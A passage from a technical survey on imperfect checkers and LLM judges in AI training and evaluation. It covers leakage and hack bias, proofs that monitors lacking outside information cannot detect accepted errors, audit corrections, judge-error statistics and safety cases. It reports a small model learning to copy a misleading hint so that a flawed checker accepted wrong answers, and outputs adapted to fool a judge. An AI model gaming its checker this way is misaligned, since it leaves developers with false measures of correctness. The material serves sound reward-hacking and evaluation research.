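They call the term (**e** − **c**)·(**c** − **r**) *leakage*. It is positive when the changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, correct answers might be longer than rejected ones, and accepted errors longer still. Training that lengthens answers then moves the model from rejected answers toward correct ones, and then toward accepted errors.

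The term *q*‖**e** − **c**‖² is the *hack bias*. Accepted errors earn the same reward as correct outputs, so they influence the model in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. The term is never negative, so only negative leakage can offset it. It also grows with *q* if the vectors stay the same, so accepted errors can speed up their own growth.

Moya and colleagues simulated a small choice problem in which they could compute every quantity exactly. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4*q*, so *q* should initially grow if it starts above 0.25. When *q* started at 0.1, reward and correctness both improved. At 0.3, correctness rose and later fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout. They then kept the starting *q* at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected outputs. With leakage at +1, correctness declined after a brief rise, and with leakage at −3 it kept improving. Training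 can therefore improve one model and worsen another that has the same initial accuracy and checker error rates. This fits the finding of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that those rates predict training outcomes poorly.

The same thing happened with a real but very small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a twelve-digit answer. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits but at least one error elsewhere, so copying the hint earned the reward. Moya and colleagues first taught the model to produce all three kinds of output, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. Acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

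### Reconciling the two theories

In the digit task, *J* fell from about 0.44 to about 0.01. It could not become negative, because *J* = 1 − *f* when *t* = 1. The equation for random errors predicts that correctness improves whenever *J* is positive, but here correctness fell almost to zero.

The difference comes from the assumption about errors. If errors are random, accepted errors and rejected outputs are both random samples of the model's wrong outputs, so **e** = **r**. Leakage then equals −‖**e** − **c**‖², which always outweighs the hack bias because *q* is less than 1. Since *s*(1 − *q*) = *p* and 1 − *s* = *J*(1 − *p*), the formula of Moya and colleagues reduces to

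rate of change of ln(*h*/*p*) = −*Jp*(1 − *p*)‖**e** − **c**‖².

If the model can adjust only the log odds of answering correctly, then ‖**e** − **c**‖² is 1, and the result is the equation for random errors without the factors η and σ. When accepted errors resemble rejected ones, steering the model away from the rejected errors also steers it away from the accepted ones. Copying the hint didn't resemble the rejected answers, so the rejections didn't steer the model away from it.

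The simplest example in Moya and colleagues has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable weight. Training makes the more common of the two accepted answers even more common relative to the other. If the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and the accepted error 25% of the time, training widens the gap between them in the error's favor, even though *J* is 0.69. Rad and colleagues found similar crowding out among correct methods, but here the most common accepted answer is wrong.

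### Limits of monitoring without outside information

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on detecting errors that the checker accepts during training. The limits apply to a monitor with access to the complete training record, including every prompt, output, verdict, parameter and gradient, but with no other information about correctness.

- **Detection.** No such monitor can tell whether accepted errors exist. Compare a world in which every accepted output is correct with one in which some are wrong. Start training in both with the same model, checker and random choices. The model writes the same output, the checker returns the same verdict, and the update is the same, so the records remain identical at every step. An alarm that sounds in one world sounds in the other, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
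- **Identification.** Even a monitor that knows errors exist cannot guarantee to identify them. Take a world with both correct outputs and accepted errors, and swap the two labels on every accepted output. Both worlds contain errors and produce the same record. Whatever the monitor concludes about a particular output is right in one world and wrong in the other, so in at least one of them it errs with probability of at least one half.
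- **Control.** No method that adjusts training using only the record can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct outputs. In the swapped world, the two groups trade places. An adjustment that lowers *h* and preserves *p* in the original world lowers correct outputs and preserves errors in the other.

Logging more data, querying the same checker again, and randomizing the monitor don't help. The control limit also applies to penalties such as KL divergence, which depend on the model and the reference but not on the truth. When Moya and colleagues penalized the size of the reward gradient in their simulation, changing the penalty's strength only changed which of the two worlds benefited.

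These are worst-case results. In the swapped world, correct arithmetic may count as wrong and copying a bad hint may count as right. Anyone who knows the task can rule that out, and Moya and colleagues say that a monitor may succeed on a particular task. A reviewer who recognizes code that prints the expected answers without computing them is using knowledge that the checker didn't supply. The proofs show that any guarantee needs such knowledge.

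### Correcting training with audits

An audit of an accepted output rules out any possibility in which the auditor would have reached the opposite conclusion. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which parameter changes make accepted errors more likely, then update the model in the opposite direction. Because correct outputs depend on the same parameters, this update could make them less likely too. The method therefore removes the part of the update that would change the acceptance rate. Since the acceptance rate *s* is the sum of the rate of correct outputs *p* and the rate of accepted errors *h*, any decrease in *h* from the remaining update is matched by an equal increase in *p*.

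In symbols, the correction is −λ*P*∇*h*, where ∇*h* is the gradient of *h*, λ is the strength of the correction, and *P* removes the component along the reward gradient. If λ‖*P*∇*h*‖² exceeds the rate at which ordinary training would increase *h*, then accepted errors fall and correct outputs rise at that moment. Over a longer period, with τ for training time,

*q*(τ) ≤ e^(−λκτ)*q*(0) + (*D*/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκτ)).

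Here *D* is an upper limit on the pressure toward errors, and κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is. The initial errors fade, but continued pressure can sustain some errors. For example, with *D* = 0.4 and λκ = 2, the bound on *q* falls toward 5% rather than zero.

The guarantee assumes exact gradients, accurate audits that cover every accepted error the model produces, and a κ that holds throughout the period. It also assumes that the checker never rejects correct outputs. If it does reject some, accepted correct outputs can increase while total correctness falls. Developers can instead audit a random sample and give more weight to errors that were less likely to be audited. This estimates the right correction on average, but small samples make individual updates unreliable, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors that no audit can reach.

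When Moya and colleagues audited every accepted output on the digit task, the correction raised correctness from 30.5% to 97.2%. This is an undemanding test, because a developer with all those labels could use them as the reward. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted outputs is more informative, and correctness still reached 95.2%, with about 72 audits per run instead of 293. Removing the part of the push that affects acceptance made learning faster but did not improve the final result. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with this removal and 65.6% without it, but under full auditing the method without it finished at 98.4%.

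### Hackable proxies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when optimizing a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, could make matters worse, whatever path training takes. A *policy* is a rule, possibly a randomized one, for choosing actions. A proxy reward is *hackable* if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward.

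In their example, a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner. But this proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns an expected proxy reward of 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0, although the owner prefers the second plan.

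Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward depends linearly on how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and two linear functions that increase in even slightly different directions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The problem remains even among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

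A checker with random errors can pass even this strict test. If *t* and *f* are the same for every question, its expected reward is *f* + *Jp*, which ranks policies exactly as correctness does when *J* is positive. The checker is then unhackable despite its noise, but this guarantee no longer holds once its errors depend on the output.

Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is only a possibility, and training may never encounter the policies that demonstrate it. Later work has looked for definitions closer to practice. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. They count optimizing the proxy as hacking only if it leads to lower true reward than the reference policy gets. The digit model clearly ended up worse than it started, but a model whose correctness rises and then falls partway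 back would count as hacking only under the older definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the newer definition and proves that the reward functions its method repairs cannot be hacked in that sense.

### Rare but very large errors

A checker that returns 0 or 1 can overrate an output by at most 1. A reward model may be able to overrate an output by any amount, in which case the size of its rarest errors matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true quality plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty keeps training safe.

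The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise. If scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. One such policy changes the original model so that outputs scoring above some very high *x* appear with probability *k*/*x*, which raises the average score by at least about *k*. The KL divergence is roughly *k*/*x* times the logarithm of how much more common those outputs have become, and with a heavy tail this shrinks to zero as *x* grows.

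Suppose scores above *x* originally have probability 1/*x*³. With *k* = 10 and *x* = 1,000,000, the average score rises by at least 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the original probability were e^(−*x*), the same gain would need a divergence of about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy rarely differs from the original model, so average true quality barely changes as long as true quality is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

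If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average quality without bound. The independence assumption is essential. In one counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only for mediocre outputs, so selecting for very high scores selects mediocre outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores.

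Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using random text, text from a chatbot, and a search for inputs with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous and no search can cover every possible text. They acknowledge that training may not find the policies in their proof. In earlier experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing against small reward models eventually reduces true quality. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would not cause that, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

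Limiting the reward to between 0 and 1 removes the heavy-tail problem, but it doesn't make the KL penalty a dependable safeguard. Moya and colleagues show that if training starts from the reference model and the penalty has weight β, the KL divergence stays below (1 − *s*₀)/β, where *s*₀ is the initial acceptance rate. The share of accepted errors can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. If *s*₀ is 0.7, a weight of 0.1 gives a limit above 100 percentage points, which any change would satisfy. A weight of 15 lowers the limit to 10 points, but by the same inequality the share of correct outputs can't rise by more than 10 points either.

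## Statistics for correcting a measured rate when the judge errs

Developers also use checkers to measure how well a model performs. An LLM judge grades a large sample of outputs, and the developer reports the accepted share as the success rate, or the flagged share as the rate of safety violations. If the judge errs, these shares are usually wrong, and grading more outputs doesn't correct them.

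On the easier task of the running example, the generator is right 20% of the time, but a judge with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05 accepts 23% of its outputs. After 100 verdicts, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 31%, which includes the true rate. More verdicts only make the estimate of the judge's acceptance rate more precise, so the interval narrows to 20.4% to 25.6% after 1,000 verdicts and 22.7% to 23.3% after 100,000, both of which exclude the true rate.

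Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) that the accepted share overstates success rates below *f*/(*f* + 1 − *t*) and understates those above it. For a judge with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, this threshold is 75%, so weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse. Differences between models shrink by a factor of *J*, here 0.6, so a real improvement of 10 points looks like 6. In simulations where this judge graded 1,000 outputs, the uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true success rate, except at a few values of that rate.

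### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the classical remedy in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. As before, a judge accepts a share *s* = *f* + *Jp* of all outputs, where *p* is the true success rate. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*s* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

In the running example, (0.23 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.20, the true rate. On the harder task, an accepted share of 6.8% gives back 2%.

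The denominator is *J*, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by 1/*J*. A judge with *t* = 0.55 and *f* = 0.45 would accept 47% of outputs from the generator that is right 20% of the time. If the judge happens to accept 49% of a sample, the corrected estimate is 40% instead of 20%. At *J* = 0 the formula is undefined.

When successes are rare, a small error in *f* can change the estimate a lot, even if the judge is good. On the harder task, using 0.04 for *f* instead of 0.05 gives an estimated success rate of 3.1%, using 0.06 gives 0.9%, and using 0.07 gives a negative rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within set boundaries while pursuing a goal, applies the correction to a judge that flags too many violations. It limits the corrected rate to between 0 and 1 and treats it as a sensitivity analysis rather than the main finding.

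### Calibration sets

Developers estimate *t* and *f* from a *calibration set*, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have graded. If the judge accepts 38 of 40 outputs that people called correct and 8 of 160 that they called wrong, the estimates are 0.95 and 0.05. These estimates have sampling error of their own. With *n* judged outputs and a calibration set of *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong ones, the variance that Lee and colleagues use is approximately

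[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁]/*J*².

The term with *n* shrinks as the judge grades more outputs, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. With the 200 labels above and 1,000 judged outputs, the 95% interval is about 20% ± 4.4 points, and even judging unlimited outputs would reduce the margin only to 3.4 points.

A small calibration set may contain no judge errors of one kind. For example, if the judge accepts all 40 correct outputs, the estimate of *t* is 1 and its term in the formula disappears, as if the judge could never reject a correct output. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, which gives an estimate of 41/42. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) instead draws 200,000 plausible combinations of the accepted share, *t* and *f*, and examines the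 spread of the corrected rates.

With 200 human labels, a developer could also ignore the judge and report the share of those outputs that people called correct. On the easier task this gives ± 5.5 points, so using the judge helps. On the harder task, human labels alone give ± 1.9 points, while the correction gives ± 3.4 even with unlimited judging. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is the better choice. If the judge's two error rates are equal, the correction can have lower variance only if *J* is at least 0.71, and the success rates at which it does form a range centered on 50%. For the running example's judge, that range is about 6% to 94%.

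They placed seven LLM judges on this map using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. For all seven, human votes alone would have given the lower variance. On AlpacaEval, where judging is easier, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did give a lower variance than human votes alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023. It measures how much the judge overstates the success rate on the calibration set and subtracts that from the accepted share, without estimating *t* or *f*. If the judge accepted 46 of 200 calibration outputs and people accepted 40, the judge overstated the rate by 3 points, and an accepted share of 23% becomes 20%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the calibration outputs are a random sample of the outputs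 under evaluation.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimize the variance. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with an *efficient estimator*, one with the lowest variance possible in large samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, this estimator uses the calibration set to measure how often accepted outputs are correct (83% in the running example) and how often rejected ones are (1.3%). It then weights these rates by the shares of outputs the judge accepts and rejects, which gives 0.23 × 83% + 0.77 × 1.3% = 20%.

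Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best weight matches the efficient estimator in large samples. Plain PPI has a higher variance, and the Rogan–Gladen correction has an even higher one, unless the judge is perfect. Their formulas give the following 95% margins of error for a true rate of 20%, with 200 random human labels and unlimited labels from the judge.

| Method | *t* = 0.95, *f* = 0.05 | *t* = 0.80, *f* = 0.40 |
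|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ± 5.5 points | ± 5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 3.4 points | ± 16.4 points |
| PPI | ± 3.1 points | ± 7.4 points |
| PPI++ or efficient estimator | ± 2.9 points | ± 5.3 points |

With the weaker judge, Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI both do worse than throwing the judge's verdicts away.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used 10% of each set of 414 to 494 votes for calibration and repeated the split 1,000 times. The uncorrected 90% interval nearly always contained the true win rate for one combination of judge and models, but never did for several others. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. PPI intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were 0.27 to 0.30 wide,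 with coverage close to 90%. However, the standard formula gives a width of about 0.25 from about 45 human votes alone, without using the judge. The judges' low accuracy limited what any estimator could gain from their verdicts, as their *J* was only 0.14 to 0.46.

Accepting a little bias can make the estimate more precise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's error rates to ranges that the calibration data make plausible, then find the best-fitting success rate. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

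### Certifying that violations are rare

A developer may only need to know whether the violation rate is below some limit. Then it is easier to describe the judge by what it flags. Let *d* be the share of violations it flags and *a* the share of acceptable outputs it flags. This gives *d* = 1 − *f*, *a* = 1 − *t* and *J* = *d* − *a*.

The test in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the model is unsafe, meaning that its violation rate is at least the limit α, and certifies it only if the data make this implausible. A model exactly at the limit would have a flagged share of *a* + *J*α. To be certified, a model's observed flagged share must be below this figure by more than a safety margin. The margin covers the sampling error in the flagged share and in the estimates of *d* and *a*, so a smaller calibration set makes certification harder.

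Suppose the limit on violations is 10%, and in calibration the judge flagged 19 of 20 violations and 9 of 180 acceptable outputs. The judge would then flag 14% of the outputs of a model at the limit. With 10,000 judged outputs and a 5% risk of false certification, the margin is 2.6 points, so a model passes if the judge flags less than 11.4% of its outputs, which corresponds to an estimated violation rate of 7.1% after correction. If the developer knew exactly how often the judge flags violations (*d*) and acceptable outputs (*a*), the margin would be 0.6 points, and a model could pass with an estimate of 9.4%. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap" and prove that it remains with any finite calibration set.

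For comparison, a test of 200 fresh outputs with human labels and no judge would certify the model if at most 13 (6.5%) were violations. Whether the judge makes passing easier depends on how safe the model is, though it seems to make it slightly easier in this comparison. By Feng and colleagues' large-sample condition, this judge increases the chance of certifying a good model only if the true violation rate is between about 6.4% and the limit. For safer models, human labels alone work better because most flags are false alarms and most of the uncertainty comes from *a*.

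In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, false certifications stayed near the intended 5%. Tests based on PPI often certified more of the good models than the new test did, though none matched a test with known error rates. The guarantee is approximate, because the false-certification risk is at most 5% plus an error that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor with tiny calibration sets or rare failures. They also warn against using the same labels to choose the judge and then calibrate it, because the chosen judge's error rates will look better than they are.

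### When the judge flags nothing

If a judge examines 3,000 outputs and flags none, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, so it can't serve as a safety bound. A direct calculation gives a usable bound on the flagged rate. If the judge flags a share *r* of outputs in the long run, the chance of no flags in 3,000 independent outputs is (1 − *r*)^3000. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.1%, so with 95% confidence the flagged rate is at most about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives approximately the same bound.

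If the judge flags a fraction *d* of violations, the flagged rate is at least *d* times the violation rate, and higher if the judge also flags acceptable outputs. If *d* is 60% and the flagged rate is at most 0.1%, the violation rate is at most 0.1%/0.6, or about 0.17%. Lowering this bound to 0.1% would take about 5,000 outputs with no flags.

The 60% catch rate also needs evidence. Suppose it comes from a trial in which the judge caught 30 of 50 known violations. For rare failures, Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. With the 5% risk of error split equally between the two rates, the flagged rate is at most 0.12% and the catch rate is at least 45%. The bound on violations then rises to 0.27%. If the real violations are of a kind that the judge catches only 5% of the time, the original 0.1% bound on the flagged rate allows a violation rate of up to 2%. The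 calculation also assumes that the rest of the safety argument holds, including that the 3,000 outputs resemble those in deployment.

A judge that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs should flag about 150 of 3,000, so flagging none would suggest that something in the pipeline has broken. People can review every output that such a judge flags. If they correctly find no violations, the same bound holds, with *d* as the share of violations that the judge flags.

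### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much any unbiased method can gain by combining a judge's yes-or-no verdicts with randomly chosen human labels. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even unlimited verdicts improve the estimate at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²) would. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

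People still have to estimate how much the judge's mistakes distort the measured rate. When those mistakes are at least as common as the model's failures, this takes nearly as much work as counting the failures directly.

A judge's agreement rate doesn't show how many labels it saves. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every output agrees with the truth 90% of the time but saves no labels. A judge with the same agreement rate that makes only false rejections makes a set of labels as informative as one 1.8 times as large, which is the most possible at this accuracy and agreement rate.

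On the easier task, where the running example's judge errs on 5% of outputs and the generator succeeds on 20%, adding the judge to a set of labels gives the same precision as collecting 3.7 times as many labels without it. On the harder task, the multiple is only 1.3. Swapping the names "correct" and "wrong" leaves ρ² unchanged, so the limit also applies when successes are rarer than the judge's mistakes. This matters for safety because violations are usually rare. If one output in 1,000 is a violation, a judge must be right on more than 99.9% of outputs before it can save more than half of the labels.

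Dorner and colleagues found that actual savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for PPI rises from two to four.

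### When the calibration no longer applies

Developers who want to save on human labels by calibrating a judge once can't reuse a PPI correction when the success rate changes. Subtracting the 3-point overstatement measured on the easier task from the judge's rate on the harder one would give 3.8% instead of the true 2%. Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer in this case, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it, but it requires *t* and *f* to stay the same across tasks, and they often change.

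Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Sharing one calibration between two models can produce a confident conclusion that the worse one is better, as it did in this case study. Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model before sharing a calibration, which requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to save.

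With agents, the judge's errors can depend on the trajectory, the record of an agent's actions. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis in which three judges recognized 84–88% of successes among the shortest trajectories but only 18–48% among the longest. If *t*₀, *f*₀ and *J*₀ come from calibration and *t*, *f* are the judge's true rates for a new agent, the corrected success rate is off by

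[*p*(*t* − *t*₀) + (1 − *p*)(*f* − *f*₀)]/*J*₀.

In the running example, an agent with longer trajectories might lower *t* from 0.95 to 0.75, and the correction would give 15.6% instead of 20%. In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that 95% intervals from a reused calibration contained the true value 1.6% of the time. The corrected scores never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts.

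Their remedy is to audit a random sample of each agent's own outputs. A statistical model predicts from the verdict and the trajectory whether each output is correct. Each prediction error found in an audit is weighted by the inverse of that output's probability of being audited, so an error on an output with a 10% probability counts ten times. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the evaluator sets the audit probabilities. In the benchmark, coverage returned to about 94–95%. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses a similar principle to compare an updated model with its predecessor. A judge helps decide which of the two models' disagreements people should label, and a bad judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result.

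Evaluators who check results as they come in need wider confidence intervals. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 outputs, it contained the true value at every step in only 53.5% of simulated runs. An interval designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%.

Errors are larger when training has adapted the outputs to the judge. Suppose the stock phrase in the earlier example causes all of the judge's false acceptances, and half of the wrong outputs contain it after training. If 20% of outputs are still correct, the judge accepts 59%, and correcting that rate with the old calibration gives an estimated success rate of 60%. The correction also fails if a developer submits only outputs that the judge accepted. On that set *t* and *f* are both 1, so the same verdicts can't be used to estimate how many outputs are correct. Both cases require fresh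 human labels on the new outputs.

All of these methods assume the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that with imperfect labels, a calibration set measures the judge's agreement with the annotators. If annotators on the harder task independently mislabeled 5% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, they would label 68 of 1,000 outputs correct, but only 19 of those would actually be correct. The judge would then appear to accept 30% of correct outputs instead of 95%, and the corrected success rate would be 6.8% instead of 2%.

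If the annotators' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's, the calculation can correct for those mistakes. But people and judges may accept the same persuasive wrong answers, and then the judge looks more accurate than it is. Even a few bad labels can matter. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, changing seven of 600 labels was enough to erase the difference between two experimental conditions.

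## Safety arguments that assume a correct checker

Developers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation present their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Several AI companies have since committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for their most capable models.

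A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence or on an assumption. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), a report from the research institute SRI, gives a small software example. The claim that the software is correct depends on four others: that the specification is correct, that the tests were properly generated, that the software passed them, and that the test oracle is correct. Test data support the claim that the software passed, but the claim about the oracle has no support and appears in the diagram as an assumption with 92% confidence.

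### How doubt about an assumption limits confidence

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculate how much doubt such an assumption adds to a claim. Suppose α is the probability that the claim is false even though the evidence is good and the assumption holds, and *p* is the probability that the assumption is false. If we cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, total doubt is α(1 − *p*) + *p*. With α and *p* both at 10%, doubt is 19% and confidence is 81%. More testing can reduce α, but even unlimited testing would leave 10% doubt.

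A developer can add a second line of argument that rests on a different assumption, as engineers did for the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. Suppose the figures above apply to each line, and two valid lines give no more confidence than one. Doubt is then α(1 − *r*) + *r*, where *r* is the probability that both assumptions are false. If the assumptions fail independently, *r* is 1% and confidence rises from 81% to 89.1%. If *r* is 5%, confidence is 85.5%, and if the assumptions always fail together, confidence stays at 81%.

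Bloomfield and Littlewood think the two assumptions are unlikely to be independent. Discovering that one is false shows that people understood the system less well than they thought, which is a reason to doubt the other.

### Doubts about the specification and the oracle

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, study two arguments for the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 occasions when it has to act. In the testing argument, engineers run the system thousands of times, and an oracle decides whether each response is right. The proof argument relies on a mathematical verification that the system meets its specification.

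The model is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities and how they depend on each other, which shows how evidence about one quantity changes the probabilities of the others. It has separate variables for whether the specification is correct and whether the oracle is correct. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumption that every system passes every test if the oracle is wrong and passes verification if the specification is wrong.

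The two doubts are linked because people usually derive the oracle from the specification. An omission in the specification, like the missing discount in the online shop's requirement, would affect both the proof and the tests.

In the most encouraging example, the system passes 4,602 tests without a failure and also passes verification. Either result alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and together they leave 4.5%. The example is more favourable than it looks, because the probability that the specification and the oracle are both wrong is 10%, whereas independent errors would make it 17.5%. Littlewood and Wright give the covariance as +0.075, but their probabilities imply −0.075. If it were +0.075 and everything else stayed the same, their formula would give a doubt of about 9%.

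In another of their examples, which has the more plausible kind of link, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right. The chance that both are wrong is 10%, rather than the 4% it would be if they were independent. Adding the proof to the tests then reduces doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

### When good results lower confidence

Adding a second line of argument can also lower confidence, even when its evidence is all favorable. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, confidence starts at 80%. A successful proof alone would raise it to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. With both results, confidence is only 96.7%, so an assessor who already has the test results becomes less confident on learning that the proof succeeded.

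This happens because the proof's success is surprising. The assessor in this example thinks the system has only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so verification should almost certainly fail if the specification is right. If the specification is wrong, verification succeeds whatever the system is like. Success is therefore evidence of a wrong specification, and the probability of one rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this example, a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, which makes the 10,006 passed tests worthless. When there are no test results to undermine, the proof helps on balance, because it rules out almost every faulty system if the specification is right.

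Passing tests alone can also lower confidence in a safety claim. In another example, the assessor expects a failure about once in 2,500 demands, so 17,921 tests should produce about seven failures. When they produce none, the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%, and confidence in the safety claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8%.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce these results. They found the examples by numerical search and concede that some of the inputs look unrealistic, such as near certainty that the specification is right. The assumption that a wrong specification lets everything through probably strengthens the effect, though they think a milder assumption could still produce it. They found no case in which adding failure-free tests to a helpful proof lowered confidence.

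### A worked example with a weak oracle

Bloomfield and Rushby adapt this model to ask how much a better oracle would help. In their example, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. The software has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is, and a 50% chance otherwise. The oracle is usually correct if the specification is, and almost never correct otherwise.

Because an oracle is hard to assess directly, they consider assessing the specification first. Testing goes ahead only if reviewers are highly confident that the specification is *testable*, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it captures the real requirements. The table shows what this changes.

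| | No requirement | Testable specification required |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Chance that a correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Chance that a system that passes is correct | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Chance that a system that fails is correct | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The requirement stops more than half of the false acceptances, but confidence in a system that passes rises by only 0.36 percentage points, because the inputs already make the software 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. Passing multiplies the odds of correctness by *t*/*f*. With the weak oracle, this factor is about 3, so the probability that the software is wrong falls from 1.5% to 0.5%. With a testable specification, the factor is about 7.5, and the probability falls to 0.15%. If the software had been equally likely to be right or wrong before testing, the same pass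 rates would give 75% confidence with the weak oracle and 88% with the testable specification.

Without the requirement, a system that fails testing is still more likely than not to be correct, because incorrect systems are so rare that most failures come from oracle errors.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe their inputs as "plucked from the air" and value the example for the relationships it shows. One printed input appears to be wrong. Their table gives an incorrect system a 5% chance of passing with a correct oracle and a 30% chance with a bad one, so its overall chance of passing can't be the reported 33.07%. Replacing the 30% with about 86% reproduces all the reported results. With 30%, an incorrect system would pass 13.7% of the time, or 7.6% with a testable specification. The point about starting beliefs holds with either figure.

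### Rules for combining doubts

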